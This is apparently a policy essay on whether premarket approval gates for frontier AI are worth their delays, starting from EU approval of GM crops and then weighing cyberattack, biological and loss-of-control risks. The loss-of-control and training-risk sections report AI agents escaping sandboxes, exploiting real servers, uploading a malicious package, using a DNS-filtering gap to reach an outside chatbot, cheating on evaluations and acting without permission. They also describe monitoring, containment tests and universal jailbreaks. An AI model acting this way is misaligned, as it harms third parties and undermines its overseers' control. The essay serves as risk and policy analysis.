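# Premarket approval of AI when catastrophic risk is real: which delays are worth paying for and which are waste

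## The EU's gate for GM crops and the two ways a gate can err

Premarket approval bars a company from selling or releasing a product until a public authority permits it. Most countries require it for new medicines, and many also require it for pesticides, food additives and genetically modified (GM) crops, which are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly instead of by ordinary breeding. An *approval gate* is any rule of this kind. Liability law, by contrast, lets a company release a product without prior permission and makes the seller pay for damage later.

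Legislators and researchers have also proposed gates for frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable of their time. People debating these proposals often cite the European Union's system for GM crops as a warning. In the usual account, it held back useful crops for decades to protect Europeans from food risks that were largely imaginary. The accuracy of that account matters to anyone designing a gate against a danger that may be real.

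An authority that must approve products before they are sold can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a product that turns out to be harmful (a *false approval*), or it can block or delay one that would have been safe enough (a *false refusal*). Delay counts as refusal because a safe crop that waits eight years for its permit is kept off the market for those years, just as if it had been refused. Statisticians call the two mistakes type I and type II errors, but fields differ on which is which, so the plain names are less likely to confuse.

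| | Approved | Refused or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful product** | False approval: the harm reaches the public | Correct refusal: the gate prevents the harm |
| **Harmless product** | Correct approval: the public gets the benefit | False refusal: the public loses the benefit, for good or for the length of the delay |

An authority that becomes stricter without getting better evidence makes fewer false approvals and more false refusals.

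### How the EU decides on a GM crop

EU law on GM crops rests on the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act against a possible danger before science has established it. The process of genetic modification triggers the law, whatever the traits of the finished plant, so every GM crop needs its own authorisation (Smart, Blum and Wesseler 2015, *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*). A company can apply to sell the crop as food and feed, to import it for processing, or to have farmers grow it.

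1. The company applies to the competent authority of one member state, which passes the dossier to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food risks.
2. EFSA assesses whether the crop is safe for people and animals and, if farmers are to plant it in the EU, for the environment. For cultivation a member state also carries out a risk assessment, according to a flowchart in the European Commission's *GMOs* (2016). EFSA publishes its opinion, and the public has a month to comment.
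3. Within three months of the opinion the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision to grant or refuse the authorisation. The Commission may depart from EFSA's view, the news service EUbusiness notes, but must then justify doing so.
4. Experts from all the member states vote on the draft in a standing committee. Approval takes a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant 55 per cent of the states, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.
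5. If the draft fails to win that majority, the Commission either amends and resubmits it or takes it to an Appeal Committee, where the states vote again at a higher level. A qualified majority against the draft in the Appeal Committee ends the application.
6. If the Appeal Committee reaches no qualified majority either way, the European Commission has to take the final decision itself. An authorisation lasts at most ten years, after which the company must renew it.

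Since April 2015 a national government may also ban cultivation on its own territory after the EU has approved a crop.

A recent application went through both halves of the procedure. According to a document on the European Parliament's website (2026), EFSA concluded on 20 June 2025 that a GM maize was as safe as its conventional counterpart. The standing committee voted on the draft decision on 14 October, and there was no qualified majority against it. Most applications go on to the last step because the states almost never reach a majority for or against.

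EFSA assesses only a crop's risks, and Smart and colleagues cite critics who fault it for ignoring any benefits. The member states therefore vote with a scientific estimate of the harm a false approval might do, but none of what a false refusal would forgo. The results differ sharply by use. By 2015 the EU had authorised 61 GM crops for import and processing but only one for cultivation, while the United States had approved 115 for cultivation. European livestock therefore eat imported GM soybeans that European farmers may not grow.

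### Whether GM food is riskier to eat

The fullest review of the question is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a 20-member committee of the US National Academies. The committee examined almost 900 publications and heard 80 speakers. It drew on several kinds of evidence, none conclusive alone. Chemical comparisons found differences between GM plants and their conventional relatives, but within the range that existing varieties already show. Feeding studies in rodents often used too few animals to detect a real effect, but the committee judged that the large body of studies, taken together, showed no harm. Health records for farm animals, from before GM feed was introduced until well after, showed no adverse change.

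The committee also had something close to a natural experiment, because North Americans had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s and western Europeans mostly had not. If the food caused chronic disease, disease trends in the two regions should have diverged. The committee found similar patterns in both regions for cancer, coeliac disease and autism, and no link between GM food and obesity, type 2 diabetes, kidney disease or food allergies.

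The committee therefore found no evidence that these foods were riskier than their conventional counterparts. It worded the finding carefully because subtle effects can escape close scrutiny, there were no long-term case-controlled studies, and nearly all the crops then on the market had been given only herbicide resistance, insect resistance, or both. Claire Robinson, writing for the campaign site GMWatch, says the review passed over signs of toxicity in the feeding studies and relied on flawed earlier reviews. The committee itself conceded that many of those studies were poorly designed. But her objection concerns the rodent experiments, and the livestock records and the transatlantic comparison do not depend on them.

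Later work found similar results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption*, pooled 58 feeding studies of maize, rice and soybean, most of them 13-week experiments on rats, and compared 25 indicators such as organ weights and blood chemistry. A few indicators differed, but none of the differences came with signs of disease. For example, animals that ate GM maize had slightly heavier livers relative to body weight, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the team removed two studies. With 25 indicators and three crops, chance alone would produce a handful of such results. Monsanto, a seller of GM seed, supplied some of the studies, which is a fair reason to want other kinds of evidence as well.

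In *Genetically modified foods and human health*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the year in which the trend in cancer incidence changed in each of 27 countries with the year in which that country first authorised GM food for sale. If the food had caused cancer, the changes should have followed authorisation at a regular interval. For all cancers together the average gap was 3.7 years (95 per cent confidence interval −0.3 to 7.6), and single countries ranged from a change 21 years before authorisation (Nigeria) to one 22 years after it (Argentina). The method is crude, because the year of authorisation is a poor guide to how much GM food people ate, and changes to screening and health care would hide a small effect. The study adds a little support to the 2016 findings but could not have established the conclusion alone.

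The reassurance covers only foods that some regulator had examined and passed, not every plant that a laboratory could make. A crop carrying a new allergen would be dangerous, and the National Academies committee warned that tests before sale could miss an allergen to which people had never been exposed. The committee and the EU agree that some screening is worthwhile. The committee recommended testing new plants according to their traits, whichever breeding method produced them.

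### What remains in dispute

People disputed the environmental effects of GM crops as well as their safety as food. The National Academies committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental damage, but added that long-term ecological change is hard to attribute to any one cause. It gave the decline of the monarch butterfly as an example. Glyphosate, the weedkiller that most herbicide-resistant crops tolerate, also kills the milkweed on which monarch caterpillars feed. Studies up to March 2016 had not shown that this caused the decline, but researchers had not agreed to rule it out.

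Some harms did occur. Weeds in many places evolved resistance to glyphosate after farmers sprayed it year after year. Insects evolved resistance to the toxin in insect-resistant crops where farmers did not keep refuges of ordinary plants nearby. In India, the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, now widely survives two such toxins. The crops also brought gains, including less insecticide spraying and often a greater variety of insects on farms.

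Herbicide use is harder to assess. The weight of herbicide used per hectare fell when farmers first adopted resistant crops, but the decline generally did not last. The committee considered this measure nearly useless anyway, because a kilogram of one chemical can be far more toxic than a kilogram of another. Official bodies disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans, and EFSA later judged a cancer risk unlikely. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the reported "possible" links between GM crops and disease, such as one with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, to herbicide exposure rather than the modified food.

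Control of the seed supply is another issue. Patents allow well-funded companies to limit what small farmers and independent breeders can do. In the United States and Brazil, farmers have had fewer non-GM varieties to choose from as GM ones have spread. The committee could not say whether concentration in the seed market had raised prices, and called for research.

Mampuys (2020), in *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations as a Wicked Problem*, observes that most member states voted to ban GM crops on grounds other than safety, and argues that more scientific study will not end a conflict that is partly about values. If the EU's gate was meant only to keep out dangerous food, it prevented very little. But if voters also wanted a say over farming and corporate power, some of what critics count as error was policy, pursued through a procedure that is ostensibly about risk.

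### What the delay cost

The best-known estimate concerns Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost by not introducing the rice between 2002 and 2012. It takes the expected health gains from the pessimistic scenario in an earlier study of India and measures them in disability-adjusted life years, which add years lost to early death and years lived with illness. India lost about 1.42 million such years over the decade, or 2.04 million if later years count as much as earlier ones. At a deliberately low US$500 per life year, the smaller figure is worth about $707 million.

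Their second figure, $199 million a year, often appears beside the first and means something else. It is an inference about what Indian officials must have feared. In the model, a government suspects that the rice may carry some large, irreversible cost *G*. It can approve at once, or wait until it learns whether *G* is real. Write *V* for the value of the programme apart from *G*, *q* for the chance that the fear proves groundless, *h* for the yearly rate at which the answer may arrive, and μ for the discount rate. Approving at once is worth *V* − *G*. Waiting is worth *qVh*/(μ + *h*), because the programme goes ahead only if the fear was groundless, and then late. Waiting is the better choice once *G* exceeds

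*G*\* = *V* × (μ + (1 − *q*)*h*) / (μ + *h*).

The two economists put *V* at $2.76 billion, *q* at one half, *h* at 0.1 (an answer after ten years on average) and μ at just under 3 per cent. *G*\* is then $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for a decade. They reason that since India waited, its government must have acted as though the hidden cost were at least that large.

Both numbers depend on assumptions that critics have attacked, most importantly that the rice was ready in 2002. Critics pointed out that more than a decade later nobody had brought it to market. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected it by 2002, and that regulation slowed the breeding because each genetic insertion needed its own clearance, so developers worked on one at a time instead of testing many in parallel. That plausibly explains some of the lost time, but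 it does not show that regulators caused all ten years of delay, and any years that breeding would have taken anyway must be subtracted from the total. Critics also objected that vitamin supplements, fortified food and better diets can do the same job. The reply was that these had been available for years while the deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that the rice would be cheap, at $3 to $19 per life year saved in the Indian study.

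The $199 million figure is even less reliable. The model assumes that only the government's fear could hold the rice back, so any other obstacle, such as disappointing yields or farmers' indifference, would be counted as fear. It also subtracts *G* in full from the value of approving at once, although the officials in the model see only a 50% chance that *G* is real. Weighting *G* by those odds would double the threshold. The optimistic health scenario raises it to $11.6 billion. The figure is therefore an imprecise measure of political pressure, and the study's estimate of life years is more reliable.

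Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, applied similar reasoning to three African staples: a cowpea that resists the pod borer, an insect-resistant maize, and a disease-resistant cooking banana. They modelled supply and demand for each crop and assumed that adoption of the new variety would rise gradually to 40 per cent after 20 years. They added the value of reduced stunting in young children, at $1,000 per stunted child, to the gains of farmers and consumers. The ranges below come from two methods of estimating how much the extra food would reduce stunting.

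| Crop and country | Cost of a one-year delay (US$ million) | Cost of a ten-year delay (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cowpea, Benin | 2 | 17–20 |
| Cowpea, Niger | 15 | 124–126 |
| Cowpea, Nigeria | 33–47 | 279–392 |
| Maize, Kenya | 22–50 | 184–419 |
| Cooking banana, Uganda | 57–97 | 479–819 |

The economists estimated that a one-year delay in approving Nigerian cowpea would lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. This thirtyfold range shows how uncertain it is to estimate deaths from harvests. They also assumed that each crop could go to farmers immediately. That was untrue of the Ugandan banana, the largest entry in the table. Developers expected to release one version in 2020, and the economists could not find out what had happened to the other.

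The cowpea's benefit looks real but smaller than first estimated. Nigerian farmers began planting it in June 2021. A later study, *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*, estimates the present value of its net benefits in Nigeria at $336 million, roughly half the $710 million that Wesseler and colleagues had calculated for farmers and consumers, before counting any gain in nutrition. Early anecdotal reports from growers describe higher yields and less spraying.

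None of these sums measures the cost of the EU's own approval system, because the governments of India, Kenya and Uganda made the decisions in question. Giddings, Atkinson and Wu (2016), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimate that the restrictive climate, which they blame on campaigns that began mainly in Europe, could cost poorer countries up to $1.5 trillion by 2050. That figure is an upper bound for all restrictions worldwide, so it doesn't show the cost of any one approval system. Within Europe, Smart and colleagues point to disrupted imports of animal feed and to plant research that moved abroad. A cautious reading is that poor countries lost hundreds of millions of dollars and many healthy years of life because useful GM crops were delayed, and that Europe was responsible for an unknown part of that loss.

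### Visible and invisible mistakes

The standard explanation for why officials wrongly refuse products, despite the scale of the harm, is that they are less likely to be blamed for it than for a wrongful approval. When a regulator approves a food that poisons people, the victims can be identified, doctors trace the cause, and a parliament wants to know who signed the permit. When a regulator holds back a food that would have prevented blindness, children go blind as they would have before it was invented, and no family can show that the missing permit was the reason. The refused product also leaves no record of use. Correct and wrongful refusals, the two cells in the right-hand column of the table above, therefore look alike to outsiders, and an official who wrongly refuses can nearly always claim to have been prudent.

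An official who cares about a career will then demand more proof than the public interest warrants. Wesseler and Zilberman list re-election, administrative power and budgets among the reasons decision makers listen to opponents. In their model, less is lost by waiting for an answer when one seems likely soon, so a new allegation, even an unfounded one, is most effective at stopping a crop just before approval. The Scientific American opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the figure of 1.4 million life years to demand that those who cause a delay be held accountable for it, as others are for harmful products.

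The complaint is a persuasive account of incentives, but the GM studies do not test it. They measure losses, and their claims about motive are inferences from those losses. A minister who votes against a crop because constituents dislike industrial farming may be representing them faithfully, without thinking about blame. Officials also face pressure to approve, since a company with a product to sell has every reason to publicize the losses from refusal.

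More important, the complaint depends on the product being harmless. That is a reasonable claim about GM food in hindsight, after hundreds of millions of people had eaten it for two decades. Nobody has comparable evidence about the frontier models of the next few years. Many researchers fear that such models could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, or that people could lose control of them, and neither harm would be easy to reverse. The benefits lost by delaying a model would be as hard to see as those lost by delaying the rice, and officials would have the same reasons to be cautious. But caution that seems excessive for rice might be about right, or too little, for a product that could cause a catastrophe.

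## Is the feared harm real, and would the gate prevent it?

A delay at an approval gate can be justified only if the feared harm has a real chance of happening and the gate removes a meaningful share of that chance. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the gate and *r* is the share of that probability the gate removes, the gate lowers the probability by *p* × *r*. For the GM foods on the market, *p* turned out to be tiny, so even a perfect gate could have reduced the risk only slightly. A large *p* does not justify a delay by itself, though, because *r* may be close to zero. For example, if a model is most dangerous while its developer is still training it, a gate that controls only sales leaves most of the danger in place.

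Three factors determine *r*: the share of the danger that arises after the gate, the chance that the authority recognises and stops a dangerous model, and the share of the harm that other models would not cause anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that half the danger arises after release, the authority stops 60 per cent of dangerous models, and other models would cause 30 per cent of the harm regardless. The gate then removes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, of the danger, and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe falls to about 1.6 per cent. Because these factors are multiplied, a delay at the gate does not reduce the danger if any one of them is zero. Precautions that the developer would have taken without the gate do not count towards *r*.

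### Cyberattack

Researchers have tested frontier models more thoroughly for the ability to attack computer networks than for most other dangerous abilities. The latest large test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models before and after release. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how three OpenAI models performed on AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated network that a model must break into without human help.

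The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route deliberately left for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way in.

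| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

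Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and nobody was defending the network. The models had no passwords, but a configuration error gave them more internal access than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold in the network would. The news site Thesis9 notes in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the test therefore cannot show whether a model could escape detection or do serious damage on a live network. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on the models' abilities, since they can probably do more than this one range required.

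The missing safeguards matter less than they may seem to. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards on and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. But in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's refusals, even against the best-defended systems. And a thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not face OpenAI's filters.

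A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, used real software and hardware instead of a simulation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so the best-protected targets were still out of reach for both.

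OpenAI labels a model "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI applied the label to GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that. The ability to break into defended networks is therefore established. No cyber range test has measured how often an attacker could turn a break-in into a catastrophe, such as shutting down a power grid or a hospital system for weeks. That depends on the defenders and the systems.

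### Biological misuse

The fear about biology is that a model could guide someone with little training through work that now takes specialists. Tests of knowledge give this fear some support. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) gave expert virologists and AI models difficult questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The experts averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 44 per cent.

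Laboratory biology takes manual skill as well as knowledge. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with access to AI models completed the core sequence, against about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but is weaker evidence about later ones. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

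The evidence for this harm is weaker than the evidence for cyberattack, but the worst outcome, an engineered pandemic, is far worse. The evidence will probably stay weaker because no one can ethically run the full experiment with a dangerous pathogen. AISI can repeatedly let a model attack an invented company, but an authority judging biological risk will have to reason from partial tasks and harmless substitutes.

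### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot stop or correct it. Nobody has observed this on a large scale, but evaluators have observed smaller parts of it, some outside simulations.

By July 2026, AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that models earned high scores without doing the task as intended. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant harmful code in software that other people will install. AISI also disclosed that during one of its routine tests, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Agents are models that work through many steps by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a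 command line.

Developers have had similar incidents. In July an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and exploited systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three escapes. An outside partner had misconfigured the network isolation. The models scanned public internet addresses and reached real servers, and in one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. The two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

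Three in 141,000 is a low rate, but it is hard to interpret. It includes only the escapes that the review found, and most of the runs presumably took place behind isolation that worked. In some of these cases, a model told to attack a simulated network may have attacked a real server because it could reach one, with no aim beyond finishing the exercise. That would be a failure of judgement and containment, and it would still harm the server's owner, but it would not show that the model wanted power or would resist correction.

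The claim that these incidents point to catastrophe is an inference. People who fear catastrophe argue that training rewards whatever scores well, that more capable models will find more ways to score well against their developers' wishes, and that at some level of ability humans will no longer catch them. Doubters answer that the known cases were caught, that developers can fix isolation and monitoring as they fix other engineering faults, and that misbehaviour in a test is weak evidence of a lasting goal. The incidents so far fit both views, but they rule out the older position that models would never act outside their instructions against real targets.

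Estimates of the probability of the worst outcomes vary by more than a factor of ten. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated a narrower risk, that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics. Both sets of estimates predate the incidents of 2026, and nobody can check either against past cases. A designer can at least ask whether a gate would be justified at both ends of the range.

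### Why past safety is weak evidence about a stronger model

GM food had produced no comparable warning signs after two decades of consumption. This was evidence against the chronic illness people feared, because such illness would have affected many people year after year, and the foods they were eating changed little.

When a catastrophe is rare, a few years without one barely help to distinguish a serious danger from none. If frontier models carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the probability of four years without one would be 0.98⁴, or about 92 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there were no risk. After four such years, someone who began evenly undecided between these two possibilities should lower the probability of the first only from 50 to 48 per cent.

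This calculation overstates how reliable the record is, because it assumes that the product stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt on the Zero Energy range, but its successors solved it in every run they completed. A regulator who had judged the new models by Sol's record would have been wrong within months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish even AISI's easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported at the time. AISI also tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

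Very large numbers of people use current models every day, which is good evidence that those models, with their safeguards in place, do not often cause disasters. This evidence applies to a new model only as far as its capabilities resemble those of current models, and developers build frontier models to be more capable.

### How far a drug-style gate would reach

Even a large *p* does not settle *r*. The most careful treatment of *r*, Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), starts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and is the usual model for an AI approval gate. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. Much of the benefit comes before the decision, because companies test more when they expect a demanding regulator.

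Premarket approval works for drugs under conditions that people tend to take for granted. The regulator knows which molecule it is evaluating and which company is responsible for it. It knows most of the ways a drug can injure someone, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. It can also see that trials are taking place, and a company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

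The first difficulty is that customers can change a model after approval, by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or connecting it to tools. Either can alter the danger, whereas every tablet of an approved drug contains the same molecule. In October 2026, AISI studied protein-design models whose developers publish the weights, and found that removing hazardous material from the training data worked well as a safeguard but that further training could undo it. An authority might approve such a model on sound evidence and see someone turn it into a different product within a week. Constant modification also makes evidence harder to pool, because an accident with one version of a model may reveal little about the next, whereas doctors can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule.

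Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two levels of uncertainty about the harm itself. At the first, which they take from the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. At the deeper level, they cannot even complete the list. They connect this to what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Before 2008, US officials tested the mortgage lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac against hard times, but never against a fall in house prices as severe as the one that came. A capable model may also behave well during testing but differently afterwards.

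The third difficulty is that the risks spread. A bad drug injures the people who take it, but someone can steal a dangerous model, copy it or develop an equivalent in a country with no gate. In July 2026 AISI found that openly published models matched leading closed models released only four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. It cautioned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. If they do, refusing a single release only delays attackers' access to an ability by some months, though that delay may be valuable to defenders.

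Enforcement would be hard even if these problems had answers. When the FDA approves a drug, it often makes the company promise further studies. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 promises attached to drugs approved in 2008. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody monitors AI developers on anything like that scale.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that a gate is impossible. They think it becomes more workable under certain conditions:

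- Few companies can afford to build frontier models, so the authority knows whom to watch.
- Training takes so much computing power and electricity that a regulator or a data-centre owner can detect it.
- Evaluators agree on standard tests and on early indicators of catastrophic harm.
- Countries adopt common minimum rules and share what they learn about development elsewhere.

AISI's test goes some way towards the third of these for cyberattack. An outside body obtained a model before release, set it a hard task and got a clear result. No test of loss of control is nearly as clear, so a gate would currently have a higher *r* for cyberattack than for loss of control. AISI's test was an evaluation rather than an approval, so the release did not have to wait for the result, as it would have under a gate. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it within days, and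 AISI published its findings two weeks later.

Carpenter and Ezell would rather build up to a gate gradually, through lighter rules such as registration and accident reporting. Drug regulation in the United States grew that way. A 1906 law let the government remove medicines already on sale, premarket approval followed in the 1930s after a crisis, and Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. But they concede that gradualism has a serious weakness, because if the first clear lesson is a catastrophe, people may not recover from it to apply what they learned. For harms of that size, some of the regulatory structure has to exist before the evidence is complete.

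### Danger before release

A frontier model can do damage before any customer has seen it, unlike a molecule that fails its trials and sits on a shelf. During training, the model runs code, uses tools and tries one method after another to complete its tasks. It may also be less safe at this stage than it will be later, because models under development may not yet have completed their safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

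OpenAI began to act on this danger in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development, and that it halted internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the risks of building and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. By then it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

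A new incident followed on 20 September. According to 北京商报, an agent assigned to find information first tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, to contact a public chatbot outside its training environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and three minutes later the alert reached human reviewers, who intervened. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It also decided not to restart the run in which the incident occurred, even though the rewards in that run had already penalised such escapes.

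The escape was minor, and OpenAI rated it less serious than the one in July. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the company, which has an interest in appearing both powerful and responsible. But it shows that a release gate cannot prevent escapes by unreleased models. The agent belonged to a research model that no customer could use, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's public services ran normally throughout the pause. A government could have refused every new OpenAI product that month without affecting the escape, so a release gate has an *r* of zero for this danger.

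OpenAI's rules already cover development as well as release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development for one at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after OpenAI announced the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides OpenAI's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. An approval gate could use the same divisions, with a fourth for publishing a model's weights.

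| Permission needed before | What the authority can examine | Dangers that arise after this point |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Containment, monitoring, and tests of the previous model | Escape during training, theft of the weights, and all the dangers below |
| Internal use with tools | Tests of the new model and its conduct in training | Unauthorised action inside the company's networks, and the dangers below |
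| Release to customers | Tests of the finished model, with safeguards on and off | Misuse by customers and harmful action on their systems |
| Publication of the weights | How easily further training removes the safeguards | Misuse of copies that nobody can recall |

An earlier gate covers more of the danger but leaves the authority with less evidence, because a model cannot be tested before it is trained. The authority would have to judge the training environment instead. OpenAI showed what such evidence might look like when it set its strongest models to attack its own containment. They escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company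 has since cut frontier models off from the internet during training. An authority could require tests like these, and the repairs they lead to, before it allows a training run to start.

A permit is also a one-time check, and the September agent got out during a run that was already under way, where continuous monitoring caught it. A gate before training would therefore need lasting conditions, such as alarms, staff with the power to halt a run, and a duty to report escapes. These are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the model use it covers. Enforcing the conditions would also be harder than policing sales. The authority could detect a large training run from its demand for chips and electricity, but it would need inspectors or reliable access to a company's records to detect internal use of a finished model.

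A release gate still helps protect against misuse, because most people who might misuse a model can't access it until it is released. But its effect on the other dangers depends on what the developer does with the model before release. If an authority delays a finished model for six months while the company keeps running thousands of its own agents on it, the public is safer from misuse during that time, but the danger of an escape stays the same.

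## Putting a price on each error

A gate may lower the probability of a catastrophe and still lower it by too little to be worth the wait. Write *L* for the harm the catastrophe would do and *C* for what people lose through the delay, both in dollars. With *p* and *r* as before, the delay is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The left side is the expected harm the gate prevents by avoiding false approvals. *C* is the loss to society from a false refusal, which occurs each time the gate holds back a harmless model.

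### What a false approval costs

Economists value protection against death by looking at what people pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. That sum is the "value of a statistical life", and US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they write safety rules.

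In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the figure of $10 million a life to human extinction. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. If the danger might occur once in the next ten to twenty years, people could spread the cost over that period, and spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year would be reasonable, provided the spending was effective.

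Jones compares this with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3 per cent of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP as they cut back on work, travel and shopping. He argues that a country that sacrificed so much against that risk should be willing to pay at least as much against a larger one. But the comparison supports a much lower price than $10 million a life. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk would be worth about 13 per cent of one year's GDP, whereas $10 million a life makes it worth $100,000 a head, or nearly 120 per cent. Jones concedes that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues put the justified sacrifice at 28 per cent of GDP for a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

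The $10 million figure comes from risks far smaller than 1 per cent, and it overstates what people could pay to avoid much larger ones. At that rate, avoiding a 50 per cent chance of death would be worth $5 million, which nobody on an average wage could pay. Jones's full model allows for this because each further dollar spent on safety hurts more as people have less left to live on.

All these sums are what complete protection would be worth. How much a country should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In the model, the best share of GDP to spend, *s*, satisfies

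*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

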